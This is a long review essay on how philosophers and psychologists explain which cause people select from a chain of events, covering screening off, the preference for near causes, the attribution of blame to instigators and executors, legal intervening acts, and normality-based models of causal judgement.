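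In 1992, Elliott Sober disputed Brandon's uses of screening off, including the idea that an event in a chain explains better than the events it screens off. One difficulty is that the phenotype lies between the genes and the offspring, and in any simple chain of uncertain steps the nearer cause screens off the farther one, so the result for deer may reflect only the order of the causes. Another is knowing where in the chain to stop. Whether the wolf caught the deer screens off the deer's speed, at least for the offspring it might have had afterwards. If screening off made for better explanations, we should say that some deer left fewer offspring because wolves caught them, without mentioning that they were slow. Similarly, the temperature of the engine block screens off the pump, but "the engine overheated because the block got too hot" explains almost nothing.

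Sober's side seems to have the stronger argument. Screening off concerns how well we could predict E, but someone who asks for an explanation usually already knows that E happened. The owner of the overheated car does not need a better estimate of the chance that it would overheat. If he knows that the pump broke, the missed service can still explain why it broke, and it raised the chance of a break from 5% to 50%. A far cause may also hold across more circumstances than a near one, a separate merit that screening off does not measure.

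Brandon's argument is more persuasive about the narrower question of what selection acts on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes four questions that people have confused under the heading of units of selection. One is which entity interacts with its surroundings as a whole, so that some copies spread and others don't. For that question, it makes sense to look for the cause nearest to survival and reproduction. Another is who benefits from evolution in the long run. Richard Dawkins answers that genes do, partly because he requires a beneficiary to be what starts the causal pathway, so for his question we look to the far end of the chain.

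### Expecting effects to fade

If chains of uncertain steps are common, people might reasonably expect effects to weaken with distance. The psychologist Peter White tested this by asking people to imagine a disturbance to one species in a food web and judge how much the populations of other species would change. They tended to judge that the effects weakened as they spread, which he called the dissipation effect. *The dissipation effect* (White, 1999) reports that this happened whether or not participants saw a diagram of the web, and whether they judged the change after one year or after ten. The effect was strongest soon after the disturbance but never quite disappeared. In three other experiments, White ruled out that people gave smaller estimates for remote species only because they felt less confident about them.

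Attenuation limits how much a cause can change the *probability* of an outcome, but not the outcome's size, so it does not justify this expectation. A slightly misplaced label on a wire contributed to the collapse of a bridge. In a food web, a modest fall in the number of predators can let their prey multiply. In *Treating symptoms or root causes*, a study of how people choose between interventions, Müller (2026) cites White's work as evidence that people assume dissipation by default, even where it does not occur. Müller adds that they therefore expect an intervention to work less well the more steps separate it from the outcome.

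The second claim goes further than White's 1999 results, in which dissipation depended on the structure of the food web and not on the number of links between the disturbance and the species. Branching may partly explain this. Stephan, Engelmann and Waldmann (2023) found that the more effects a cause has, the weaker people tend to think each link is, as if the cause were a fluid dividing among pipes. They found this for causes that vary in amount, but not for causes that are simply present or absent. A species that many others eat would be a cause that varies in amount, although the study did not test food webs.

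People can also mistake extra detail for extra distance. Müller cites earlier research in which describing the mechanism between a cause and its effect could make the connection seem less direct, and therefore weaker or less certain. Suppose we learn that skipping the service raises the chance of a worn seal by 0.6, and that a worn seal raises the chance of a pump failure by 0.75. The chain now has another link, but skipping the service still raises the chance of a pump failure by 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, and the chance of overheating by 0.36.

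## What people choose when asked to explain a chain of events

Near causes usually predict an outcome better than far ones, but this does not show that people choose them as explanations. Psychologists have studied this choice by describing several events that led to an outcome and asking people what caused it, who was to blame or what could have gone differently. Much of the evidence that people prefer near causes comes from stories in which the earlier event did not cause the later one. When each event does cause the next, the answers depend heavily on whether the causes are human actions and on what the people in the story intended.

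### The later of two events

Psychologists often cite Dale Miller and Saku Gunasegaram's *Temporal order and the perceived mutability of events* (1990) as evidence that people favour the most recent cause. In its best-known story, Jones and Cooper each toss a coin, and both win a large prize if the coins match. Jones tosses heads, then Cooper tosses tails, so neither wins. Segura and McCloy's *Counterfactual thinking in everyday life situations* (2003) reports that most people thought the outcome could most easily have been different if Cooper had tossed heads. People also tended to expect Cooper to feel guiltier and Jones to blame him.

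The two tosses do not form a causal chain, because Jones's heads did not make Cooper's coin land tails. Cooper's toss came later, but both tosses were one step from the outcome. The participants were also imagining how things might have turned out differently and predicting guilt and blame, rather than choosing an explanation.

Another of the 1990 experiments has the same limitation. Students tried to predict the questions on a test and guessed wrong. They criticised the teacher less if the teacher had written the questions before they guessed. The study is good evidence that order in time affects blame, but because neither event caused the other, it does not show how far back people trace a causal chain.

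The effect of order is also weaker in more ordinary stories. Segura and McCloy asked 132 students to read about Maria, who did several unrelated things at home, such as ironing and making a phone call, and then had a car accident. The students completed Maria's thought about which one she could have skipped to avoid the accident. When Maria had done nine things, 26% of the students chose the last, and no more than 10% chose any one of the others. When she had done six, 18% chose the last and 17% the third. When she had done three, 29% chose the last and 19% the first, a difference that could easily be chance.

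People may have a good reason to single out Cooper's toss. Spellman (1997) proposed in *Crediting Causality* that people credit each event with the change it made to the probability of the outcome, given what had already happened. Alicke, Mandel and colleagues (2015) apply this rule to the coin game in *Causal Conceptions in Social Explanation and Moral Evaluation*. The players' chance of winning is 50% both before and after Jones's toss. Cooper's toss then reduces it to zero, so his toss gets all the credit for the loss.

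The same rule can favour the first event in a causal chain. If every domino in a row is certain to knock over the next, the first push makes the last domino's fall certain, and the dominoes in between don't make it any more likely. In the fleet of cars from the previous section, skipping the service raises the chance of overheating from 21% to 50%, and the pump's failure then raises it to 90%, so the pump would get somewhat more credit (40 percentage points against 29). But if the pump always failed after a missed service, the missed service would get all the credit. A near cause therefore gets more credit only if the outcome was still quite uncertain when it occurred.

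Spellman's four experiments with college students supported the rule for both kinds of sequence, but it fails in some other cases. Alicke and colleagues describe a story in which one rival gives a crime boss a lethal dose of poison, and a second rival kills him by running his car off the road before the poison can work. The poison had already made his death certain, so under the rule the poisoner should get the credit. Most people instead named the second rival as the cause. They were right, since the poison did not kill him, and their answer suggests that people consider how an outcome came about as well as how likely each event made it.

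### Order against a broken rule

Reuter, Kirfel and colleagues (2014), in *The good, the bad, and the timely*, compared how judgments of cause are affected by the order in which people acted and by whether someone broke a rule. In their story, Alice and Zoe work for a company whose central computer, unknown to anyone, sends an empty email to a non-existent address whenever two people are logged in at once. Each of 1,283 people read one of 18 versions of the story and answered who had caused the result.

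When Alice and Zoe logged in at the same moment, 81.5% of participants said that both had caused the email. When one logged in half an hour after the other, 43.9% named only the later one and 39.5% named both, so order clearly mattered. As in the coin game, neither woman's action caused the other's.

Breaking a rule had a larger effect than acting last, even though the rule had nothing to do with emails. In some versions, the company allowed only Alice to log in during the morning, so that Zoe would be free to answer the phone. When both logged in together one morning, 80.4% named Zoe alone as the cause of the email. When Zoe logged in first and Alice followed, 62.7% named Zoe alone and 14.7% named Alice.

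Participants were also reluctant to name a cause when the result was bad and nobody had broken a rule. When the simultaneous logins deleted important customer emails, 43.2% said that neither woman had caused the result, compared with 11.1% when the computer only sent an empty email. Reuter and colleagues asked who caused the result instead of asking for an explanation, because they regard these as different questions. Someone who says that neither woman caused the deletion might still explain it by saying that both had logged in.

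### Physical events and human actions

Hilton, McClure and Sutton (2010), in *Selecting explanations from causal chains*, studied chains in which each event caused the next. When all the events were physical, people tended to prefer the more recent cause, which is more direct evidence of a preference for near causes than the coin game. But when the far cause was a human action, they traced the outcome back through the near cause to that action. On this pattern, people would blame an overheated engine on the broken pump if the pump failed because a seal wore out, but on the owner if it failed because he chose to skip the service.

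The same three psychologists had already compared voluntary actions with physical causes in *Judgments of voluntary and physical causes in causal chains* (McClure, Hilton and Sutton, 2007). In four experiments about bad outcomes such as forest fires, people judged voluntary actions to be the better explanations. This preference depended more on how far people thought society could control each kind of cause than on how much each cause changed the probability of the outcome, which generally did not predict it. Someone who wants fewer forest fires can discourage people from lighting them but can do little about the wind, so the result fits the view that people select causes they could usefully change.

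Probability may still play some part. In the 2010 study, people's preferences were related to how sufficient they thought each cause was to bring about the outcome, and these judgements partly accounted for the preference for human actions. If people think that someone who sets out to start a fire will probably succeed, they may prefer the action partly for that reason and partly because society can discourage it.

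Neither explanation directly addresses why people stop at an action instead of asking what led to it. Hart and Honoré held that people treat a deliberate act as the end of the search. Another possible reason is that people assume decisions have few causes, and so see less reason to ask what led to them. Strickland, Silver and Keil (2016) found in *The texture of causal construals* that people estimate fewer causes for psychological events than for physical ones, and are more inclined to think of physical events as the result of linear chains of causes. The studies did not test where people stop tracing causes, however, so this explanation is only plausible.

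David Lagnado and Shelley Channon (2008), in *Judgments of cause and blame*, asked people to rate the events in stories that ended badly. People rated intentional actions higher for both cause and blame than unintentional actions or physical events, and they rated later events higher than earlier ones. Lagnado and Channon also varied how foreseeable the harm was. In one of their stories, described by Alicke and colleagues, Lucy assembles a flat-pack chair, which collapses under her sister. People blamed Lucy more if she had expected the chair to fail, and also if it was objectively likely to fail.

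### An instigator and an executor

In Lagnado and Channon's stories, no person's action caused another's. Cheung, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain*, therefore studied crimes in which an instigator tells an executor to attack a victim, so the instruction leads to the attack, which leads to the harm. Across four studies with British participants, people consistently held the executor more responsible than the instigator.

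The first study used a story about a killing. Adam contacts Ben online, meets him, gives him specific instructions for attacking Veronica and tells him to make it look like an accident. Ben attacks her, and she dies of her injuries. At trial, Ben says he would not have done it without Adam's instructions, and Adam says Ben's actions were the main cause of her death.

Ninety participants rated each man from 0 to 100 as a cause of the death, once freely and once with the two ratings having to add up to 100. Cheung and colleagues converted the free ratings into shares and averaged the two sets. Ben, the near cause, received 58.4% of the causal responsibility, and Adam, the far cause, received 41.6%. The shares of blame were closer, at 54.2% and 45.8%, and the shares of punishment were almost the same as those of blame.

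Perhaps Ben received more because he was closer to the death. To test this, the second study added another event to the chain for about half of its 256 participants. In one of its three stories, Veronica survives the attack with a permanently damaged leg and later dies because the injury makes her fall downstairs, which puts both men further from her death. Participants judged both men to be less of a cause and to deserve less punishment, but did not reliably blame them less.

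Leaving aside variation due to other factors, this extra distance accounted for only about 2% of the variation in causal ratings, while the difference between instigator and executor accounted for 31%. The comparison is rough because each participant rated both men but read only one version of the story.

The effect of the extra event also varied between stories. In the one about Veronica, it made people judge the two men about equally, as it had in an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers. In the other two, people still judged the executor more harshly. There, the executor was a friend or acquaintance of the instigator, and Cheung and colleagues suggest that his willingness to help without a clear incentive made him seem a worse person. The study was too small to compare the stories reliably.

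The third study varied what each man intended. Adam told Ben either to kill Veronica or only to rough her up, and Ben either killed her deliberately or went further than he meant to. The 136 participants held Ben more responsible than Adam when Adam had wanted only an injury. When Adam had wanted her dead, they did not reliably distinguish between the two men on cause, blame or punishment. Ben's intention made no clear difference, but the study had too few participants to detect a small effect.

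Participants in this study also drew diagrams of what had caused what. About 72% drew a chain from Adam through Ben to the victim, and a third of these added a direct arrow from Adam to the victim. The kind of diagram people drew did not predict how they divided the responsibility, so their preference for the executor does not seem to result from misunderstanding the chain.

The fourth study, with 384 participants, varied the two men's intentions as well as their distance from the death. People again judged the executor to be more of a cause than the instigator. The gap narrowed if the instigator wanted the victim dead and widened if the executor did. The extra event no longer reliably affected judgements of cause, blame or punishment, but it did make people think the death was harder for the men to foresee.

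Cheung and colleagues conclude that intention matters more than proximity. This seems right about the distance of both men from the death, but their studies cannot show that proximity matters little in general, because an executor always acts after the instigator and is one step nearer to the harm. In the fourth study, this difference in roles still mattered much more than intention. It accounted for 39% of the variation in causal ratings, while the effect of each man's intention on the gap between their ratings accounted for only 1% or 2% by the same measure.

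Overall, participants considered the executor more of a cause of the death than the instigator, even though they thought the death was less likely to have happened without the instigator. On average, they put the chance that it would still have happened at 15% without the instigator and 23% without the executor. They also thought there was a 69% chance that the instigator would have found someone else if the executor had been unavailable. The more likely they thought this was, the more responsible they held the instigator.

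Woodward selects malnutrition over the infection that kills a patient because malnutrition is the more robust cause. The same reasoning would favour the instigator over the replaceable attacker, yet people favoured the attacker. They may choose differently in medicine, where nobody has committed a violent act.

Several differences between the two men could explain the result. The executor used physical force, and his choices determined the victim's exact injuries. Participants may also have reasoned that he had the last chance to stop. Cheung and colleagues suggest a further experiment in which the executor poisons the victim's drink and she dies immediately. His act would still be close in time to her death, but he would not have used force.

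### How courts treat an intervening act

Courts must also decide whether a second person's act relieves the first of responsibility. Lawyers call such an act a *novus actus interveniens* ("new intervening act"). Cheung and colleagues explain that the main test in both the United States and the United Kingdom is whether the first person could have foreseen the act. In *People v. Cervantes* (2001), a California case, the question was whether the second person's conduct was "so unusual, extraordinary, or bizarre" that it broke the causal chain.

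A person who hires a killer remains liable if the killer does as agreed, because the killing was foreseeable. If the second person's act was unforeseeable, it becomes a "superseding cause" and the first person is not liable for the result. The rule is harder to apply when someone orders a beating and the attacker decides to kill. The instigator could foresee a serious injury but perhaps not a murder, and courts disagree on how specifically a defendant must have foreseen the harm. They may also consider whether the second act was voluntary, independent, criminal or remote, but they do so inconsistently.

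Ordinary judgements partly follow the law. In the third study, people held the instigator less responsible when he had not intended the death and so would have been less able to foresee it. But the criminal law in both countries treats someone who hires a killer as at least as culpable as the killer, and often as more so. Participants held both responsible, but usually judged the killer more responsible than the instigator.

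This difference could matter in court because jurors are ordinary people. Lagnado and Gerstenberg argue in *Causation in legal and moral reasoning* that legal concepts of causation are closely related to everyday causal reasoning. But the law sometimes holds people responsible for reasons other than their causal role. For example, Alicke and colleagues note that a bar owner may face criminal penalties because an employee served alcohol to a minor, even if the owner took every reasonable precaution.

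### Preferences for the first cause

Some researchers have found that people prefer the first event in a chain, which is called a primacy effect. Segura and McCloy cite a 1987 study by Wells, Taylor and Turtle as evidence that people who imagine how an outcome could have been different tend to change the first event in a causal chain. Reuter and colleagues cite two other studies, from 1982 and 1989, to support the view that people single out the initiating event as the cause. These results conflict with those of Hilton and colleagues, who found that people prefer recent causes in physical chains. Spellman's rule could reconcile the findings if the first event made the outcome nearly certain in some stories but not in others.

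People may also favour a first cause because the story mentions it first. Three experiments in *The blame game*, an investigation of how grammar affects blame, showed that people blamed whoever the story mentioned first more than whoever it mentioned last, regardless of the order in which the events had happened. Spellman likewise found that people's judgements depended on both the order in which they learned about events and the order in which the events occurred. Stories often start with the first event, so an experiment can easily confuse the effects of the two orders. The preference for the later player in games like the coin toss does not have this problem, since Segura and McCloy report that it persists when the story mentions the later player first.

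People may also give far causes more credit than a chain of probabilities would justify. A leading model of causal judgement assigns the far cause less credit than the near one, because effects weaken along an uncertain chain. Rehder, Zheng and colleagues tested this model and others in *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, using a story about hormones in mice.

The 47 students learned that hormone A usually produced B, and that B and C could each produce D. When a mouse had all four hormones, the students discounted A, the more distant cause of D, less than the models predicted, though this does not mean that they preferred A to B.

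### First answers and further questions

People asked for a single explanation may leave out other causes they believe in. Weeks and Lupfer (2000), in *Religious Attributions and Proximity of Influence*, gave people sixteen short stories and asked them to explain the event in each, then to give any underlying explanation. In the first of two experiments, participants answered an interviewer in their own words and cited God more often as an underlying influence than in their first answers. For example, someone might first attribute a patient's recovery to a surgeon and then say that God had guided the surgeon's hands.

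There was no such difference for Satan or for supernatural agents outside religion. In the second experiment, a computer offered underlying explanations that depended on the participant's first answer. The results again suggested that people see God as working indirectly, to an extent that depended on how religious they were. Earlier researchers had mostly asked about immediate causes, which may be why they recorded relatively few religious explanations.

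Weeks and Lupfer's study shows that people can offer a deeper cause when asked for one. Some may have had that cause in mind from the start, while others may have thought of it only because of the question. The study does not show that people's first answers generally cite nearer causes, because Weeks and Lupfer called the first answer "proximal" and the underlying one "distal" by definition.

### Which way each factor pushes

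These experiments used such different stories and questions that it would be unwise to rank all the factors below by strength, but the direction of their effects is clearer. Only some of them favour the near cause. The two that Reuter and colleagues tested concern independent acts rather than links in a chain.

| Factor | Effect on the choice | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| All events in the chain are physical | Towards the near cause | Hilton and colleagues |
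| The far cause is a human action and the near one is physical | Towards the far cause | Hilton and colleagues |
| One person carries out another's instructions | Towards the near person, though the far one keeps a large share | Cheung and colleagues |
| The instigator intends the final harm | Towards the far person | Cheung and colleagues |
| The executor intends the final harm | Towards the near person | Cheung and colleagues |
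| The first event makes the outcome nearly certain | Towards the far cause | Spellman |
| One of two independent acts comes later | Towards the later act, or both | Reuter and colleagues |
| One of two people acting independently breaks a rule | Towards the rule-breaker, even if the other acts later | Reuter and colleagues |

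## Unusual events and imagined alternatives

According to the leading psychological theory of causal selection, rules and rarity influence which cause people pick by affecting which alternatives they imagine. *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection* (Quillien and Lucas, 2023) gives the example of a forest fire that needed both lightning and oxygen. We can easily imagine the same day without lightning, since most days have none, and the forest would then have survived. It would also have survived without oxygen, but hardly anyone imagines that. We therefore say that the lightning caused the fire.

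In this theory, a near cause has an advantage over a distant one only if people find its absence easier to imagine, or if its absence would do more to change the outcome.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017), in *Normality and actual causal strength*, turned the theory into a formula. They suppose that someone judging whether C caused E imagines the situation many times, sometimes with C and sometimes without it. When C is absent, the person checks whether E fails to happen, which tests whether C was necessary. When C is present, the person checks whether E still happens if other conditions vary, which tests whether C was sufficient. The causal strength of C is the proportion of these checks that it passes:

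strength of C = P(not C) × necessity of C + P(C) × sufficiency of C

Here P(C) is a person's tendency to imagine C happening. Icard and colleagues assume that this tendency increases with how often C happens and how closely it follows rules about what ought to happen.

Suppose a fire needs both a lit match and dry leaves, and the two occur independently. Lit matches are rare, with a probability of 0.1, while dry leaves are common, with a probability of 0.9. Both were necessary for this fire, so each has a necessity of 1. A lit match starts a fire whenever there are dry leaves, so its sufficiency is 0.9. Dry leaves catch fire only when there is a lit match, so their sufficiency is 0.1.

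- Match: (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 0.9) = 0.99
- Leaves: (0.1 × 1) + (0.9 × 0.1) = 0.19

The leaves get a low score because people usually imagine them present, and leaves rarely burn without a match. When an outcome needs two causes, making one more common always lowers its score, unless the other is certain to occur.

With the same probabilities, Hart and Honoré's cigarette and breeze would also score 0.99 and 0.19, so the measure favours the cigarette, to which they also trace the forest fire. If the breeze is replaced by a person who pours petrol on the dying flames, an act with a probability of 0.001, the petrol scores 0.999 and the cigarette drops to 0.90. The cigarette is no less necessary than before, but it now needs a much less likely event to produce the fire.

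Psychologists call this drop causal superseding. Jonathan Kominsky and his colleagues had already found it in experiments that Icard and colleagues describe. In one, Alex wins a game if a coin lands heads and two dice total more than a certain number. He gets heads and rolls a 12. Participants gave the coin less credit when Alex needed more than 11 than when he needed more than 2. The coin scores 0.51 on the measure in the first case and 0.99 in the second. Breaking a rule had a similar effect. When a motion detector went off because Suzy and Billy were both present, people considered Suzy less of a cause if Billy wasn't allowed to be there.

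The formula also led to a new prediction about outcomes that either of two causes could have produced alone. If both occur, neither is necessary and each is sufficient, so a cause's strength is P(C), and people should favour the more normal cause. Icard and colleagues tested this in two experiments, one on broken rules (426 participants) and one on unlikely events (370). Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that a person or event had caused the outcome.

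| What the outcome needed | Rule broken | Rule kept | Unlikely event | Likely event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both causes | 5.61 | 3.37 | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| Either cause | 3.25 | 4.18 | 3.89 | 4.67 |

The preference reversed as predicted. This is strong evidence for the theory, because a simple tendency to blame rule-breakers would make them seem more of a cause in both rows.

The order of events seems to follow the same pattern. Quillien and Lucas cite evidence that people imagine alternatives to recent events more readily than to early ones, which could explain why a basketball team's last-second shot gets more credit than its earlier points. If so, the preference should also reverse when either event alone would have been enough, and they report that people do then favour the earlier event. A general preference for the latest event would not produce this reversal.

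### The measure in a causal chain

Icard and colleagues designed their measure for two independent causes of one effect and left other arrangements to later research. To apply it to a chain A→B→E, we have to decide what necessity and sufficiency mean when one cause produces the other. The simplest choice is to treat both as probabilities under intervention. Necessity is the chance that E would not happen if someone prevented the cause, and sufficiency is the chance that E would happen if someone brought about the cause.

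If every link is certain and E has no other causes, preventing either A or B always prevents E, and producing either always produces E. Both causes therefore score 1, however rare they are, and the measure gives no reason to prefer the near cause.

In the fleet of cars from the earlier section, the links are uncertain. Owners skip the service on 20% of the cars, and the pump fails in 14%.

- Pump failure (B): (0.86 × 0.9) + (0.14 × 0.9) = 0.90
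- Skipped service (A): (0.80 × 0.86) + (0.20 × 0.50) = 0.79

The near cause wins, but only because effects weaken along an uncertain chain.

The skipped service's score of 0.79 doesn't by itself show that it caused the overheating. On this simple reading, a magpie landing on the bonnet would also score about 0.79 if magpies almost never did so, because most engines don't overheat when no magpie has landed. We can therefore use the scores only to rank events that we already know to be causes.

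The original measure avoids the magpie problem because it tests necessity in the actual circumstances. Suppose we know that this engine would have been fine with a working pump, and the pump would have kept working if the owner had booked the service. Both causes then have a necessity of 1, and their scores rise to 0.99 for the pump failure and 0.90 for the missed service. The magpie made no difference to this engine, so its score falls to almost zero.

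On this second reading, a distal cause can outrank a proximal one if it is unusual enough. If fewer than about 1% of owners skipped the service, and the other figures stayed the same, the skipped service would score slightly higher than the pump failure. We should then expect people to explain an outcome by a sufficiently unusual earlier cause rather than by the fairly ordinary failure it led to.

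### What almost happened

Quillien and Lucas keep the imagined alternatives but replace necessity and sufficiency with a correlation. In their model, a person imagining an alternative leaves some facts as they were and lets others vary. Each fact has a fixed chance of staying the same, which they estimated at 73% from their experiments. Otherwise, the person picks its value again at random, according to its usual probability. If a player with a 10% chance of drawing a coloured ball draws one and wins, he draws one again in about 76% of the imagined rounds. The more strongly drawing a coloured ball correlates with winning across these rounds, the more people consider the draw a cause of his win.

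To test this, Quillien and Lucas had participants play a game with three urns of 20 balls, containing 1, 10 and 19 coloured balls. A player draws once from each urn and wins by getting at least two coloured balls. Participants then saw someone else win with three coloured balls, and rated from 1 to 9 the extent to which he won because of each draw. The average rating was 6.5 for the urn with 10 coloured balls, 5.5 for the urn with 1 and 5.1 for the urn with 19.

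Any two coloured balls would have won, so no single draw was necessary. The correlation model predicts people's preference for the middle urn. In many imagined rounds, the player draws a coloured ball from the easy urn but not from the hard one, so whether he wins depends on the middle urn. Icard's measure predicts that people will favour the easy urn, which they rated lowest.

In another version, the player drew a black ball from the easy urn and won with the other two. The hard urn now scored 7.7 and the middle one 6.4. The urns' contents had not changed, so participants must have considered what happened in this round as well as the general odds.

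In a game with two colours of ball, however, Icard's measure matched the average ratings better than the correlation model did, with a correlation of 0.98 against 0.80. The two models fitted individual ratings about equally well.

The most relevant of these experiments for causal chains used a game like pinball. A top flipper directs a ball to one of two lower flippers, which sends it either into a bucket or off the screen. In the videos that 357 participants rated, the ball always reached the bucket. They rated the top flipper 7.1 out of 9 as a reason for the win when the other lower flipper, which the ball never touched, pointed away from its bucket. The rating fell to 5.0 when that flipper pointed towards its bucket, so that the player would have won either way. The ball took the same kind of path in both cases, so someone who looked only at the mechanism that produced the win would have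 no reason to rate them differently.

Quillien and Lucas did not test their model on judgements that compare near and far causes in a chain, but we can work out what it predicts. In a simple chain with one route, correlations multiply just as changes in probability do, so the far cause's correlation with the outcome can equal the near cause's but never exceed it. Across the whole fleet, the correlation between skipped service and pump failure is 0.52, and the correlation between pump failure and overheating is 0.68, so the correlation between skipped service and overheating is 0.52 × 0.68 = 0.35. Making skipped service rarer could reverse this order under Icard's measure, but not under Quillien and Lucas's model.

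That prediction conflicts with the finding that people trace forest fires back through physical events to human actions. The model could explain this finding if people imagine more than one route to the fire. Quillien and Lucas make a similar point about a boy who breaks a vase with a ball. If he meant to break it, he would have adjusted his aim if the vase had been further to the left, so his kick and the broken vase occur together in more of the imagined alternatives. Similarly, a determined arsonist whose match went out would presumably strike another. His decision could then lead to the fire by several routes, and it could correlate with the fire more strongly than any one match does.

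### Where the models fail

Both models also fail to explain Gerstenberg and Icard's finding, described earlier, that people were equally likely to choose either of two blockings when each was enough to keep a ball from going through a gate. If one blocking happens 80% of the time and the other 20%, Icard's measure scores them 0.8 and 0.2.

*Unifying inference and selection in singular causal explanation* (Droop, Quillien and Bramley, 2025) reports that Gerstenberg and Icard did find the predicted preference for the more normal cause in other cases where either cause alone was enough. The difficulty may therefore be with outcomes that fail to happen. Droop and colleagues had similar trouble with these when they tested the correlation model.

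In their experiment, 284 people explained outcomes whose causes they could only partly observe. For example, a contestant on a cookery show finishes both a main course and a dessert and passes the test, but nobody says which dish the judges liked. Participants could explain the result with something they observed, such as the contestant finishing the dessert, or something they had to infer, such as the dessert impressing the judges. Among the observed events, they tended to choose the rarer one, as the theory predicts.

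Even so, the model did better when Droop and colleagues removed the part that simulates imagined alternatives. The simpler version assumes that people choose among the actual causes according to how likely each was to occur. Its correlation with participants' average choices was 0.78, compared with 0.74 for the full model, and it did much better on a measure of fit to individual choices.

People chose inferred events 61% of the time, more often than the full model predicted. Droop and colleagues suggest that people were sparing their listeners the work of making the inference. They may instead have preferred causes nearer to the outcome. In the cookery story, impressing the judges comes after finishing the dish and seems closer to passing the test, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

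Rehder and colleagues tested the correlation model more directly in 2026, using the hormones in mice described earlier. They illustrate its predictions with a chain in which cooking bacon sets off a smoke detector, which annoys the neighbours. With their example probabilities, the detector scores 0.59 and the bacon 0.33.

For the hormones, the model's predictions correlated at about 0.95 with the students' average ratings, but only at 0.73 with the ratings of individual students. A new model, in which people imagine only a limited number of alternatives, did about as well. Both models predicted ratings that were too low for the far hormone when all four were present. The study is small, but it suggests that the models overestimate how much people discount a far cause.

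### Abnormality and proximate cause in law

In law, a proximate cause is one related to the harm closely enough to make someone liable, even if many steps separate the two. In *Henningsen v. Markowitz*, a New York case, a shopkeeper illegally sold an air rifle to a thirteen-year-old boy in 1924. The boy's mother tried to return it, but the shopkeeper refused, so she hid it. Six months later the boy found it. While he and a friend were shooting at a target on a cellar door, a shot went through the door and blinded a younger child in one eye. The court held that the sale was a proximate cause of the injury.

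Knobe and Shapiro, in *Proximate Cause Explained* (2021), use the case to argue for a position between two older views. Legal formalists hold that judges first establish the cause as a matter of fact and then decide who is liable. Legal realists hold that judges first decide who should pay and then call that person's act the proximate cause. Knobe and Shapiro propose three steps. People judge whether the act itself was wrong, that judgement affects whether they see it as the cause, and the causal judgement then affects whether they hold the person liable. The illegality of the sale would explain why the court traced the injury so far back.

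They also argue that legal judgements of proximate cause use the same criteria as ordinary causal judgements, in which abnormality plays a large part. But most of the psychological evidence for abnormality's influence comes from experiments on independent causes that occur together. These experiments may not apply to the sale of the rifle, which led to the shooting through a series of other events.

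In *Who Caused It?*, Engelmann and Kirfel (2025) tested whether abnormality has the same effect in causal chains. People tended to select causes that violated a rule, but not causes that were merely rare. This supports Knobe and Shapiro's claim about wrongful acts, including acts early in a chain, but it is evidence against treating rarity and wrongness as a single kind of abnormality.

Icard's measure explains only half of this result. In a chain whose links are certain, every cause scores 1, so the measure correctly predicts that rarity makes no difference, but it also predicts that breaking a rule makes no difference. In uncertain chains, it predicts that both will usually matter.

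Engelmann and Kirfel also found that people's choices correlated only moderately with their judgements of which alternatives were relevant. The theory of imagined alternatives would lead us to expect a closer connection. People's choices also correlated only moderately with their judgements of which causes would be good targets for intervention, which is a difficulty for Woodward's view that people select causes for that purpose.

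### Causes and accountability

People may select rule-breakers because they take a question about causes to be a question about accountability. Samland and Waldmann proposed this in 2016, and argued that the question of whether a person caused something is ambiguous. It can be about what the person's action contributed, or about whether the person should be held accountable for the result. If participants are judging accountability, their answers should also depend on what the person knew and intended.

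Güver and Kneer (2025), in *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias*, discuss a story that shows why the ambiguity matters. People name a cat as the cause of an accident involving Mark, who is rollerblading. When the story adds a rule against rollerblading, they name Mark instead. On Samland and Waldmann's view, people may now think Mark should answer for the accident without having changed their minds about how it happened.

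This view fits Engelmann and Kirfel's results well, because a rare event is not an offence. It has more difficulty with the experiments in which either of two people's actions would have been enough to produce the outcome, because participants rated the rule-breaker as less of a cause. It also cannot explain why people prefer some draws from an urn to others, since nobody is accountable for drawing a coloured ball.

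Participants may also select rule-breakers as causes before any harm has occurred. In *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments*, Henne, O'Neill and colleagues showed people videos and asked what would cause a future outcome. Across four experiments, people more often selected whatever violated a norm, and this did not appear to be mainly because they saw it as an agent.

Accountability and imagined alternatives could both contribute to causal judgments. Icard and colleagues allow for this, partly because of their results for a story with a good outcome, in which two people's actions got a car started. The person who had broken a rule still seemed more of a cause when the car needed both actions, but the effect was smaller than in the stories with other outcomes. Icard and colleagues suggest that people may be reluctant to credit a wrongdoer with something good.

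## When a far cause keeps its explanatory place

We can judge whether a cause mattered by imagining the same situation without it. We can also keep the cause, change the circumstances around it and ask whether the outcome would still have followed. Far causes often fail this second test because the outcome also depends on many steps in between. Several experiments suggest that people stop accepting a far cause as an explanation when it fails this test, but still accept it when the chain leading to the outcome seems dependable.

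### Sensitive and robust causes

A cause is sensitive if its link to the effect holds in the actual circumstances but would break if they changed slightly. The more changes the link would survive, the more robust the cause is. Woodward's *Sensitive and Insensitive Causation* (2006) takes the idea from David Lewis, who illustrated it with a letter of recommendation. Lewis writes a strong letter, and X gets a job that would otherwise have gone to Y. Y takes a job elsewhere, which displaces someone else. These people meet different partners and have children who would not otherwise have existed, and those children and their descendants eventually die. None of them would have died if Lewis had not written the letter, so on his theory the letter caused their deaths. Woodward reports that every audience laughed when he presented this example.

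We readily accept that shooting a man through the heart at close range caused his death. He would have died in almost any circumstances, unless a heart surgeon had been standing by with an artificial heart. But suppose X met her future husband in a bar. If he had left a little earlier that night, their great-grandchild would never have been born, and so would never have died, even though Lewis wrote the letter.

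Only one of the two conditionals linking the letter to the death is sensitive to circumstances. "If Lewis writes the letter, this great-grandchild will die" would be false in many slightly different circumstances. "If he doesn't write it, this great-grandchild won't die" would be true in nearly all of them, because without the letter the great-grandchild would almost certainly not exist. It still seems odd to say that the letter caused the death, so Woodward concludes that people care mainly about whether a cause would still produce its effect in slightly different circumstances, and less about whether the effect would still fail to occur without the cause.

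Which changes count as small is partly a matter of judgement. Woodward suggests that people disregard changes that are improbable or would alter stable institutions, and give extra weight to changes in what someone decides. He concedes that our interests influence this judgement. But once we specify a change, whether the link would survive it is a fact about the world.

Sensitivity also differs from the weakening of effects along an uncertain chain. Suppose that in one fleet, every car that missed its service overheated, but only because the owners had all bought the same cheap seals for their coolant pumps. The missed service would predict overheating perfectly, but the link would no longer hold if the owners changed supplier.

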